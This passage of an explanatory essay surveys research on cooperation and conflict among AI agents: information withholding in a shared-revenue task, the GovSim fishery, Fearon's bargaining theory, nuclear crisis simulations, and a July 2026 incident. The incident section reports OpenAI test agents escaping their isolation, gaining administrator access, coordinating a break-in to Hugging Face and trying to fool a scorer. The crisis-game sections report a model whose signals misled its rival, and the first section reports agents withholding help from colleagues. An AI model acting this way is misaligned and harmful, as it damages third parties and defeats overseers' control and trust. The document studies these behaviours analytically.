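In a third version, the researchers hid the board showing each agent's earnings, the public messages, and the agent's record of its own earlier thoughts. They suspected that comparing revenues made agents competitive. Output rose by 49% for GPT-5-mini and 29% for o3-mini, but fell by 15% for Claude Sonnet 4, though that fall is within the uncertainty. Because the researchers hid all three at once, the gains could come from less rivalry or from having less to read.

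### What the agents wrote about their choices

Each agent also had to write "private thoughts" in every round. Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of them for phrases about withholding information, using it as leverage or putting the agent's own tasks first. They found such phrases in 39.3% of the thoughts by o3, 8.1% of those by GPT-5-mini and none of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent described a piece of information as "a great bargaining chip". The researchers infer that the failures of the models they consider unwilling were deliberate strategic choices.

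For o3-mini, however, the rate was 0.1%. Its agents almost never wrote about withholding, even though they completed an average of only 27 tasks in these runs, compared with 103 without automation elsewhere in the study. This is further evidence that something other than a deliberate strategy held them back.

The keyword search is also crude. It counts every use of "leverage", even when an agent only means that it will use some information. These false matches probably can't explain the whole gap between 39% and zero, because o3 also used a lot of other market language, such as "negotiate".

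A more serious problem is that the agents may not have known that they lost nothing by sharing. The printed instructions tell them to "transfer" information and don't mention that the sender keeps a copy. The researchers quote one of o3's thoughts as an example of defection: "Await replies before sending any information so I can retain what I need." Such caution would make sense if sending a piece meant losing it. An attentive agent could have noticed that it kept what it sent, because the paper's example of what an agent sees still lists pieces the agent has sent. But an agent that overlooked this would have made an error, which is different from wanting its colleagues to fail.

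The researchers' description of the payoffs also leaves out a possible benefit of bargaining. They are right that sending a single piece doesn't change the sender's revenue, but over 20 rounds an agent might get more help by making its own help conditional, if the others respond to such offers. Threats and commitments of this kind matter more between rivals, but they could also make withholding attractive here to an agent that wanted to maximise its own revenue. The agents were told to maximise the revenue of all, so bargaining would still be a failure to follow instructions.

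### Five agents and one lake

The older experiment gives the agents a reason to take more than their share of a shared resource. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built the Governance of the Commons Simulation (GovSim). A commons is a resource that many people can use and nobody can easily keep others from using, such as a fishing ground. If everyone takes as much as they want, the resource may collapse and leave them all worse off.

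In the main scenario, five fishermen, all run by the same model, share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, each fisherman privately decides how much to catch and earns $1,000 per ton. The simulation then reveals everyone's catch, and the agents discuss it in a group chat. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If fewer than five tons remain, the lake collapses for good. A run lasts at most 12 months, and each agent's instructions are to optimise its own long-term income.

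If h is the number of tons at the start of a month, the group can catch a total of x without shrinking the stock as long as

2(h − x) ≥ h, or x ≤ h/2.

With a full lake, the limit is 50 tons, or ten per agent. Suppose each agent instead decides to catch 12 tons a month.

| Month | Tons at the start | Total catch | Tons left | After doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
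| 3 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

The lake is empty after three months. Each agent has caught about 32 tons, compared with 120 if all of them had kept to ten tons a month for a year.

An agent can still gain by exceeding the limit alone. If the lake is full and the others keep to ten tons each, one extra ton leaves two fewer tons in the lake next month. If the group then makes up for this by catching two tons less, shared equally, the agent who took the extra ton gives up only 0.4 tons. The lake is therefore a mixed-motive setting, because all the agents want it to survive but each would prefer that the others limit their catch.

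Piatti and colleagues say they tested 15 models, although their tables list 16. Besides fishing, they used two scenarios with the same mathematics, in which shepherds share a pasture and factory owners pollute a river. The best model, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for the full 12 months in 8 of 15 runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 7 and GPT-4 Turbo in 6. Eight models emptied the lake in the first month of every fishing run.

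The results differed greatly between scenarios. GPT-4 Turbo survived in all five fishing runs but in none of the five pasture runs, while Claude 3 Opus survived in four of the pasture runs and none of the pollution runs. If selfishness had caused these failures, the agents should have failed about equally in all three scenarios, since the temptation is identical. The researchers suggest that the fishery is easier because it involves only one quantity, whereas the pasture involves both grass and sheep. That doesn't explain why Claude 3 Opus did better in the pasture, but the wording clearly mattered.

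A group can also preserve the lake but catch less than it safely could. GPT-4o always preserved the lake, but its agents caught an average of only 71 tons each out of a possible 120. In a published chat between GPT-4 agents that had caught 49 tons in total, one proposed limiting the group to 40, although 50 would have been safe.

### Knowing the limit and keeping to it

To find out whether the agents understood the problem, Piatti and colleagues gave each model separate tests of 150 questions. The agents had to predict next month's stock and calculate the largest catch that would keep the stock stable. One version of the calculation included the assumption that everyone caught the same amount. In another test, the agents chose a catch, which counted as correct if it was sustainable. The table shows results for four of the models in the fishing scenario.

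| Model | Predicted the stock | Calculated the limit, told to assume equal catches | Calculated the limit without being told | Chose a sustainable catch | Runs survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74% | 97% | 100% | 53% | 5 of 5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 50% | 98% | 71% | 35% | 3 of 5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 16% | 100% | 76% | 4% | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 68% | 61% | 1% | 1% | 0 of 5 |

GPT-3.5 often couldn't work out the limit, so inability is enough to explain its failures. Llama 3 70B's failures are harder to explain, because it calculated the limit perfectly when told to assume equal catches but almost never kept to it when it chose its own catch. Its lake collapsed in the first month every time.

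That gap could mean that Llama 3 70B was greedy, but there are other explanations. It may not have calculated the limit without being asked. It also predicted the next month's stock correctly only 16% of the time, so it may not have foreseen the effects of its choice. Or it may have expected the others to take everything. If four agents are about to empty the lake, a fifth can't save it by holding back, so even an agent whose only goal is to preserve its long-run income does best by taking as much as it can.

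The test scores predict survival well across models. Scores on choosing a sustainable catch are the best predictor, accounting for 92% of the variation in average survival time. But agents make almost the same choice in this test as in the simulation, so a close match is to be expected. The result shows that models which overfish in the test also overfish in the simulation, but not whether they are unable or unwilling to do better.

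### Talking, and asking "what if everyone did this?"

Piatti and colleagues also added a sentence to each agent's memory before it fished, saying that the stock would shrink next month if everyone caught more than a certain amount. The sentence was based on universalisation, moral philosophers' term for judging an action by asking what would happen if everybody did it. Adding it lengthened survival by an average of four months, excluding cases in which a model had already reached the maximum.

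With the added sentence, Llama 3 70B survived in all five fishing runs, up from none. The same change occurred in the pollution scenario, but not in the pasture one. The sentence changed neither the model's goal of maximising its own income nor the incentive to overfish. This is strong evidence against the idea that the model was determined to take as much as it could.

The experiment is weaker evidence for moral reasoning, because the added sentence contains the safe amount. The agents didn't have to ask what would happen if everyone did the same, or calculate anything. They may have benefited from the number alone, from the reminder that overfishing has consequences, or from the hint that others would see the same number. Giving some agents only the number and others only the question would help separate these effects.

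Switching off the group chat tests whether agents can cooperate without making agreements. Among the four models that had survived most often, this raised the share of choices that exceeded the sustainable amount by 22 percentage points, a large and statistically clear effect. Survival time fell by only about one month, which could be due to chance. In the fishing scenario, GPT-4o still survived all 12 months without the chat, while Qwen-110B lasted longer without it (10.2 months compared with 6.6). Talking seems to make agents more restrained, but the evidence that it saves the resource is mixed.

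Only one of the tests changed the agents' goals. After three months, a newcomer joined four GPT-4o agents. The newcomer's instructions were to make money and not to care whether any fish remained. The number of runs that survived fell from 8 of 15 to 5 of 15. All five fishing runs survived, and in a published example the other agents persuaded the newcomer to take less. No run survived in the pasture or the polluted river. A difference of three runs could easily be chance. The researchers had also told the original agents to care about their village, so the test changed the goals of both sides.

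### Later tests of the fishery

GovSim's original models are now old. In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the fishing scenario with most of them and confirmed the main pattern. Large models could preserve the lake with or without the universalisation sentence, while small ones failed without it. They ran each set-up three times, which is too few to estimate survival rates precisely but enough to notice a model that always fails. DeepSeek-V3, which they added, was among the best performers, but GPT-4o-mini did poorly.

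They also mixed DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini in one group, and report that DeepSeek-V3, the stronger model, could influence GPT-4o-mini to behave more like it. If GPT-4o-mini can conserve fish alongside a stronger model, its failures elsewhere probably don't come from a fixed preference for overfishing. It may have learned the safe amount to catch from the others' messages, or merely copied their behavior.

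Researchers still use GovSim. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) runs the fishery with GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen-3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B to study how relationships between agents affect cooperation. Neither these four models nor the eight that Yadav and colleagues tested are among the strongest of 2026. The failure rates in both experiments may therefore be out of date, but the methods for separating causes could work just as well with newer models.

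### When a stated reason is evidence of a goal

GovSim is better at revealing inability than motive. If a model keeps its goal but starts to cooperate after receiving one fact, it probably overfished partly because it didn't know that fact. But if it continues to overfish, it may be greedy, distrustful or still confused. A version in which all five agents maximised their joint income would show whether agreeing on goals could keep the fish stock from collapsing without any change in the agents' abilities.

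The experiment by Yadav and colleagues starts from that agreement, at least in the instructions. Its failures show that telling agents to pursue a common goal doesn't guarantee that they act on it. It is harder to tell why they don't. For o3, there are at least three possible explanations: it wanted to earn more than its colleagues, it believed that trading was the best way to raise everyone's revenue, or it thought that sending a piece meant losing it. In the last two cases, o3 would have had the right goal but reasoned badly, so a more competent agent would have cooperated. Any of the three could lead an agent to call information a bargaining chip.

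The timing of the "private thoughts" makes them less informative. The researchers describe them as reasoning that agents produce before they act, but the required format lists the actions first, so an agent that follows it is explaining choices it has already written down. Reasoning models such as o3 also think before they write any answer, and the study doesn't analyse that hidden reasoning. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that the thoughts may rationalise a choice instead of determining it.

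An agent's stated reason is better evidence if it also predicts what the agent will do in new conditions. o3's bargaining language therefore deserves some weight, because o3 often left requests unanswered and improved most when sharing earned it money. The absence of such language is less reassuring, because GPT-4.1-mini almost never wrote about withholding and still completed fewer tasks than any other model.

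A more direct test would be to change the stated reason and see whether the behaviour changes. When Fish and colleagues inserted a sentence about price wars into GPT-4's pricing plans, the model set higher prices. Researchers could remove talk of bargaining from the notes an o3 agent receives, or tell it plainly that it keeps a copy of whatever it sends. The version that hid earlier thoughts came close to this, and o3's output rose by only 22%, within the range of chance. But that version also hid the revenue board and the public messages, and it left the misleading word "transfer" in place. If one sentence about keeping a copy made o3 share freely, that would show its apparent unwillingness was a misunderstanding.

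## Bargaining between rivals and simulated international crises

The agents fishing in GovSim could ruin a shared lake but couldn't attack one another. Rivals that can harm each other may fight over a prize instead of dividing it. War is the most studied example, and lawsuits are similar. In both, fighting causes losses for the two sides that a settlement would have avoided, so one might expect capable rivals always to settle.

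Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, explains why rivals sometimes fail to reach a peaceful bargain even when neither side makes an error. His argument is about states, but it doesn't depend on the rivals being human. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, draws on international relations and game theory to look for ways to avoid conflict between very powerful AI systems.

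### The bargain both sides should prefer

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100. If they fight, the winner takes everything, A wins with probability 0.6, and each side pays 10 for fighting. On average, fighting gives

A: 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50
B: 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30.

Any share for A between 50 and 70 is therefore better for both sides than a fight. Fearon calls this the bargaining range. It is 20 wide because the two sides would together spend 20 on fighting, so a range exists whenever fighting is costly. Even if A wants the whole prize and B hates A, there is still a deal that both prefer to war.

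Many familiar explanations of war don't address this puzzle. The lack of a world government explains why nobody stops states from fighting, but not why they would accept the losses from a fight. Nor is it enough that each side expects to gain from war, since a deal could give each side even more.

The argument assumes that neither side enjoys gambling and that they can divide the prize. If a prize such as a throne seems impossible to divide, one side can take it and give the other money or a concession on another issue. Fearon gives the example of Mafia families that used lotteries to share out construction contracts. He finds two better explanations for war between rational states. One side may have private information that it has reason to misrepresent, or the sides may be unable to commit to a deal.

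### Private information

Now suppose B doesn't know how strong A is. With probability 0.8, A is weak and has a 60% chance of winning a war. With probability 0.2, A is strong and has a 90% chance. B makes one offer, which A can accept or answer with war. A accepts 50 if it is weak, but if it is strong, it expects 90 − 10 = 80 from fighting and accepts nothing less.

| B offers A | If A is weak | If A is strong | B's average result |
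|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | A accepts and B keeps 50 | They fight and B expects 0 | 40 |
| 80 | A accepts and B keeps 20 | A accepts and B keeps 20 | 20 |

B does better by offering 50 and accepting a 20% risk of war. It should make this offer as long as it thinks A is less than 60% likely to be strong. If war follows, B will regret the offer, but it was the best choice given what B knew.

A can't solve the problem by announcing that it is strong. If B believed such announcements, a weak A could make one too and get 80 instead of 50, so B has to ignore them. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned Germany that Russia would not tolerate military action against Serbia. German leaders gave the warning little weight because Russia had a reason to give it whether or not it would fight. The German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

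A signal is more convincing if a weak side would lose too much by faking it. States can mobilise troops, for example, or make public promises that would be embarrassing to break. But such signals can make war more likely, and Fearon argues that a rational state may run a real risk of war to prove its resolve. In the numerical example, a strong A wouldn't give up anything to send such a signal, because B would then offer it only the 80 it already expects from fighting.

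Proof can also harm the side that provides it. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff estimated an even chance of winning if Japan attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about both armies. Japan couldn't just tell the Russians how good its forces were, because they had no reason to believe the claim, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder.

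### Deals that don't hold

Rivals can fight even if they agree completely about each other's strength. Suppose the prize yields 100 in each of two years, and the winner of a war keeps whatever income remains. A is building up its forces, so it would win a war this year with probability 0.3 and next year with probability 0.9. Fighting still costs each side 10.

If B fights now, it expects 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130. If it waits, A can demand everything next year, because B would expect only 0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0 from fighting then. Even if A lets B have the full 100 this year, B gets only 100 in total, which is less than 130, so it attacks now.

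Both sides would prefer a deal that gives B 70 each year to war. B would get 140 in total and A would get 60, more than the 50 A expects from fighting now. But next year A will be strong enough to demand more, and nobody can force it to keep its promise. B goes to war to avoid the bad deal it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't fear an attack by A.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to a race to develop superintelligence. It claims that private information and commitment problems both add to the risk of a pre-emptive war before one state succeeds, and that commitment problems matter more. That risk depends on whether rivals expect the winner's power to grow quickly and can see the change coming.

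An advantage for whoever attacks first causes a similar problem. Suppose A wins with probability 0.75 if it strikes first but only 0.45 if B does. Peace then requires that A get at least 65 and B at least 45, but they have only 100 to share. Fearon doubts that the advantage is often this large. He thinks it more often narrows the bargaining range, which makes other problems harder to solve.

The ability to commit can also cause a fight if the two sides' commitments are incompatible. Suppose A and B would normally split the prize 60–40. Before talks begin, A can bind itself to accept no less than 65, and B can bind itself to accept no less than 45. Each decides without seeing the other's choice.

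| | B stays flexible | B insists on 45 |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays flexible** | 60, 40 | 55, 45 |
| **A insists on 65** | 65, 35 | 50, 30 |

Each side wants to commit only if the other stays flexible. In one equilibrium, each commits half the time, so both commit in a quarter of cases. They then fight, even though neither has miscalculated or concealed its strength.

### How an error can look the same

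Suppose instead that A is strong and the evidence is available to everyone, but B misreads it and is certain that A is weak. B therefore offers 50, A refuses, and they fight. An observer sees the same offer, refusal and war as in the example with private information, where B took a sensible gamble and lost. Here, though, B made an error that a more competent agent would have avoided.

Fearon distinguishes the two cases by what each side knew. Under his strict definition of rationality, two fully rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate of who would win. Both may still be rational if their estimates differ because one has secret information, but if the cause is complicated evidence, at least one has reached the limits of its reasoning.

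Researchers can sometimes check what an AI agent knew by reading its inputs. They can also look at how often many similar disputes end in war. If B gambles sensibly, about a fifth of disputes like the one in the first table should, so if half do, B is probably misjudging something.

Full competence wouldn't prevent the wars without error, since neither side made a mistake, but agreement on goals would. If A and B cared only about their combined payoff, a weak A would have no reason to pose as strong, and a rising A would have no reason to break its promise. These wars therefore belong with the prisoner's dilemma. By contrast, either full competence or agreement on goals would prevent a war caused by B's misreading.

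### Language models in simulated crises

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of language models as national leaders. It tested five models in simulations with eight invented nations. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably. Some entered arms races, which in rare cases ended in the use of nuclear weapons. The models are now several generations old, but later researchers have built on the design. For example, *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) adapts it to measure legal and moral risks in realistic conflicts in different regions.

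In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had newer models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, six for each pair of models and one for each model against itself. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted their rival's next move, and chose a public signal and an action that didn't have to match it. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's cities. Neither side saw the other's choices until both had acted.

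The table shows how often each model reached three levels of escalation, and how many games it won against the other models.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Strategic nuclear threat or higher | All-out nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
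| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games, and also reports that each side made some kind of nuclear threat or show of force in 95% of them. King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), applies the figure to threats rather than tactical use.

The figure for actual nuclear use may be somewhat too high. Payne scores every action on a numerical scale and counts anything at or above 450 as tactical use. A threat against the enemy's cities scores 850, so it counts as use even though it involves no explosion. One Claude agent described this threat as "staying below actual nuclear use". Payne notes that models made such threats three times before either side had used a nuclear weapon. Even if those threats came in three separate games and no nuclear weapon was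 used later in any of them, about four in five games would still have involved nuclear use.

All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately in one case. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of escalation, and a rule that simulated accidents raised it to the maximum.

The models never chose any of the eight options for conceding or withdrawing. The most conciliatory action they took was to return their forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9% of choices. Rivals de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and attacks, and after 18% of actions at the level of tactical nuclear use.

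No human players took part, so these results don't show whether models are more warlike than people. The sample is also small, and according to Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows*, the study had not been peer-reviewed.

### Rules and instructions that rewarded escalation

Payne's rules explain much of the escalation. The side that took the more aggressive action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. The models received only descriptions of the actions, not their numerical values, but they could learn from earlier turns that escalation gained territory. Nuclear weapons weakened both sides' forces, but civilian deaths didn't affect the score. A game could end in victory, surrender or mutual destruction, or when it reached a time limit, but not in a negotiated settlement.

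Payne's game is very different from Fearon's bargaining problem, where both sides can gain from a deal. Its scoring makes it closer to chess, since any territory one side gained was lost by the other. More competent players might have escalated sooner. Claude won every game against the other models that had no deadline by escalating further than its opponents while stopping short of all-out war.

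The deadlines also gave losing players a reason to gamble. With a deadline, the side with more territory at the end won, and nobody could retaliate after the last turn. GPT-5.2's median peak on the escalation scale rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one. Payne warns that only certain scenarios had deadlines, so the scenarios themselves may have contributed to the increase.

Some of those stories strongly encouraged violence. According to the instructions for a scenario about a feared first strike, the enemy was about to attack, hesitation meant annihilation, and success required "decisive nuclear action". This was the scenario in which Gemini deliberately chose all-out war. In another scenario, the leader had to consider all options despite the taboo on nuclear weapons, because defeat would destroy the regime.

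The instructions also shaped how the models explained themselves. Gemini took the phrase "intuitive with bravado" from the profile of the leader it was playing, whom the instructions also described as unpredictable and cunning. It wrote that this style was a deliberate tool. Payne treats such remarks as a sign of self-awareness, but Gemini may have been playing its part well rather than revealing a strategy of its own.

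Payne replies that the same instructions produced very different behaviour. In a scenario about the loyalty of allies, a game between Claude and Gemini escalated to a strategic nuclear threat and ended after 16 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for the full 40 turns and went no further than announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. The rules and wording therefore can't fully explain the models' behaviour.

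### Misread signals and deception

The models also misjudged each other. On average, GPT-5.2 underestimated how aggressively its opponents would act. In one game, Claude was close to victory with one turn left before the deadline, and it interpreted GPT-5.2's restraint as weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won. Gemini once noted that GPT-5.2's repeated empty threats might hide preparations for a real attack, but still wrongly predicted another threat.

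Better predictions might not have kept the peace. If Claude had foreseen the threat, it might have made one first. The misreadings probably affected who won more than how far the games escalated.

Deception may have caused some of the misreadings. Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time at low levels of escalation. At the middle level, which included the first use of tactical weapons, 70% of its actions went beyond its signals, as did 60% at the highest level. Payne concludes that Claude built trust when little was at stake and exploited it later.

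Part of this pattern arises because he grouped the games' turns by how extreme the action was. An extreme action is more likely to exceed its signal than to fall short of it, even if the signals are just inaccurate. Grouping the turns by signal would give a fairer test. The rules also allowed players to signal one thing and do another, so an agent could deceive without breaking its instructions.

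The signals could do little to prevent a clash. A rival saw them only after the turn ended, so they could affect a player's reputation but couldn't warn or reassure anyone before that turn's decision. As in Fearon's model, each side also had good reason to doubt what the other announced.

### Asking models for advice one question at a time

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked models single questions instead of having them play games, which makes the effect of wording easier to isolate. They gave eight models 151 scenarios, each with a fixed list of possible responses. They varied which country the model was advising and sometimes added sentences to the scenario. Each model answered all 9,514 resulting prompts five times.

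In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or attack ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM. Nearly all of GLM's were threats, not attacks. The rate rose for three of the eight models when added sentences described a threat to the country's survival and raised the option of a nuclear strike. Wording can therefore affect what a model recommends even when its goal stays the same and no opponent is added. The models were also inconsistent, with all five answers agreeing for only 43% of the escalation prompts.

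These rates measure something different from Payne's, which seem far higher. An average game in his study lasted about 16 turns, so the two players made about 32 choices. If each choice had an independent 10% chance of being nuclear, 97% of games would include at least one nuclear choice. Choices in a real game aren't independent, but most games can still involve nuclear weapons even if the models seldom choose them.

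The answers also suggest that models draw on associations from their training text. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, even though the scenarios were otherwise identical. Jensen and colleagues note that such differences may be strategically appropriate, because countries' situations differ. They also cite a study by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English, a difference that is harder to justify strategically.

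Payne suggests that Cold War writing, which often treats tactical nuclear weapons as usable, may have influenced the models. He also suspects that later training, in which people rate a model's answers, made GPT-5.2 restrained until a deadline approached. He can't test either idea without access to the training. In an earlier tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas that he ran with Alloui-Cros, Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when it hurt their results. This offers some support for lasting differences between companies' models.

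### A simpler game of attack and restraint

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) used a much simpler game. In each period, two agents choose whether to attack or do nothing, and the game ends after any attack. The outcomes are ranked as in the prisoner's dilemma, with attacking in place of confessing. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini each played 20 games under each of four conditions.

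| Condition | Games ending in war |
|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown number of periods | 65% |
| Three agents | 81.3% |
| Agents know that there are ten periods | 100% |
| Agents can send non-binding messages | 42.5% |

Knowing which period is the last encourages war because neither agent has a reason to hold back in it. If both expect an attack then, they have no reason to hold back in the period before either, and the same reasoning works backwards to the start. The models followed this logic imperfectly, keeping the peace for an average of 1.7 periods before fighting.

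Much of the increase with three agents may come simply from having one more agent that could attack. If each of two agents has an independent 41% chance of attacking, 65% of games end in war. Adding a third such agent raises this to 79%, even if no agent becomes more likely to attack out of fear. This calculation probably overstates the effect, however, because the models differed greatly in how often they attacked.

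Almost all the wars, with and without messages, began in the first period, before agents could read each other's messages. The contents of the messages therefore can't explain most of the effect of allowing them, which Chupilkin attributes to signalling and reciprocity. The instructions about messages, or the expectation of being able to talk later, may have made the agents more peaceful from the start, which would be another effect of wording.

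It is also hard to say whether the attacks were errors. The instructions rank the outcomes but don't give them numerical values, so an agent can't work out whether several peaceful periods are worth more than one successful attack. If only the final outcome counts, attacking is the better choice whatever the other agent does, but if the benefits of peace add up over the periods, a competent pair might do better by waiting.

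Researchers could measure errors more directly by giving models a bargaining problem with explicit numbers, such as the one where B doesn't know A's strength. Flawless play would lead to war in 20% of those games, so a much higher rate would reveal mistakes. If researchers then made A's strength public, the drop in wars would show how much of the fighting came from private information. Neither Payne's game nor Chupilkin's allows this comparison.

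### Would better agents verify claims and keep promises?

More capable agents might avoid these wars by proving what they say and binding themselves to agreements. For instance, an AI agent could let a rival inspect its code, which people can't do with their minds. It could also hand control of a payment to a program that releases the money only when both sides have done what they agreed to.

Such tools would help in several of the examples. If B could reliably check A's strength, it would offer 50 to a weak A and 80 to a strong one, and they would never fight. B's average result would rise from 40 to 44, so the check is worth up to 4 to B. If a rising A could bind itself to give B 70 next year, B would have no reason to attack now.

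But the tools may not be available when they are needed. Inspecting an agent's code proves little if its owner can replace the agent afterwards, and the code doesn't reveal how many weapons a state has hidden. Companies can rely on a court to enforce a contract, but rival states may have no authority that both would obey. Power may also shift before the two sides have built a system they trust. Fearon points out that a rising state can sometimes solve this problem by giving up some sources of its new strength, but this is difficult if that strength comes from knowledge that the state can't hand over or forget.

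Transparency can also make an agent easier to attack. An agent that reveals its plans may lose the advantage they gave it, as Japan might have in 1904. A rival with a copy of a negotiating agent could also practise against it, as researchers did against KataGo. The agent would have to prove specific facts about itself without exposing everything else.

Agents can use even perfectly reliable commitments to make threats as well as agreements. An agent that can bind itself to a fair split can also bind itself to demand 65, or to cause damage unless its rival pays. The rival might otherwise ignore such a threat because carrying it out would hurt both sides, but a binding commitment makes it believable. The rival could commit in advance to never giving in, which would discourage threats if the threatening agent learned of it in time. If both commit before either learns of the other's commitment,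 the threat has to be carried out.

The order and form of commitments therefore matter as much as their reliability. In the game with incompatible demands, A and B could avoid war if each made its commitment conditional on the other's, such as "I will accept the 60–40 split if you do". They would need a way to read each other's conditions and to rule out earlier, secret commitments. This is a collective capability in Sourbut and colleagues' sense, so making either agent a better negotiator wouldn't supply it.

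## The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI agents worked together to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. Nobody had asked the agents to cooperate, and OpenAI had tried to keep them apart.

OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from advanced AI, examine the agents' messages and reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

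### From a request for help to a break-in

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each agent receives software with a known flaw and has to turn it into a working attack, then submit a hidden piece of data as proof. The instructions allowed the agents to use only that flaw. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own closed environment. Some agents had budgets large enough to run for days.

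About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release and had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. OpenAI had switched off its usual filters against dangerous cyber work because it wanted to measure everything the models could do.

| Date (UTC) | Events |
|---|---|
| 8 July | An agent that considers its task impossible posts a request for help where other agents can see it. Three hours later, 53 agents have posted 1,188 messages. |
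| 9 July | A newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget takes over the first agent's notes and starts assigning work to others. |
| 10 July | An agent finds working Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the internet and shares them. |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems, and hundreds drop other projects to join in. |
| 12 July | At about 01:30, many agents stop at the same moment, including the main coordinators. The investigators don't know why. |
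| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out the remaining agents. |

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents obtained private data and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July, when agents were also attacking its internal systems. The next day, it linked its agents to the break-in that Hugging Face had announced on 16 July.

### Impossible tasks, weak isolation and a false belief

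ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible because the given flaw doesn't allow an attack. OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Yet those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

Some of the 198 tasks may be very hard rather than impossible. Oddly, the share of unsolved tasks is lower than the estimated share of impossible ones. One possible reason is that OpenAI's scoring didn't check how an agent found its answer, so agents may have "solved" some impossible tasks by forbidden means.

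The isolation had failed before. The agents had no direct internet access, but they shared an internal service for installing software, which turned out to let them reach one another and the internet. In May, an agent in training needed a file it couldn't get, so it left a note on the service asking others to upload the file. Other agents began finding such notes the next day and wrote their own.

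On 27 June, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to a test in which agents were using the service as a message board, but the on-call responders said there was no need to stop it. A week later, the agents' heavy use crashed the service. OpenAI then found that the agents had gained administrator access. It fixed the flaw they had used, wiped the messages and resumed testing on 7 July, but the agents had a new message board the next day.

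Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) blames OpenAI for missing several warnings and failing to act on them. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response. The company adds that the leaders responsible for handling incidents didn't know at the time how important the agents' messages were.

The agents also made a mistake about how they would be scored. Within hours of setting up the board, they had found a shortcut to the correct answer for any task. But they had concluded from the paper that introduced ExploitGym that a scorer would read the record of each agent's actions and reject any answer that didn't come from exploiting the intended flaw. They spent days looking for ways to deceive this check. OpenAI hadn't set one up, and according to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already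 had.

Hundreds of agents took this belief from the same paper, much as the teams that Yu and colleagues tested took errors from a shared text. The belief was hard to test because an agent normally stopped running once it submitted an answer and couldn't report its score to the others.

### What the agents were after

OpenAI calls the agents' behaviour reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way the designers didn't intend. The agents were trying to get a passing score, and many had concluded they couldn't get one honestly. The investigators used AI agents to classify the reasons given by 100 of the attackers that joined during the busiest hour, and each attacker could have several reasons.

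| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find a solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Explore because the opportunity was there | 44 |
| Carry out another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Reset the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

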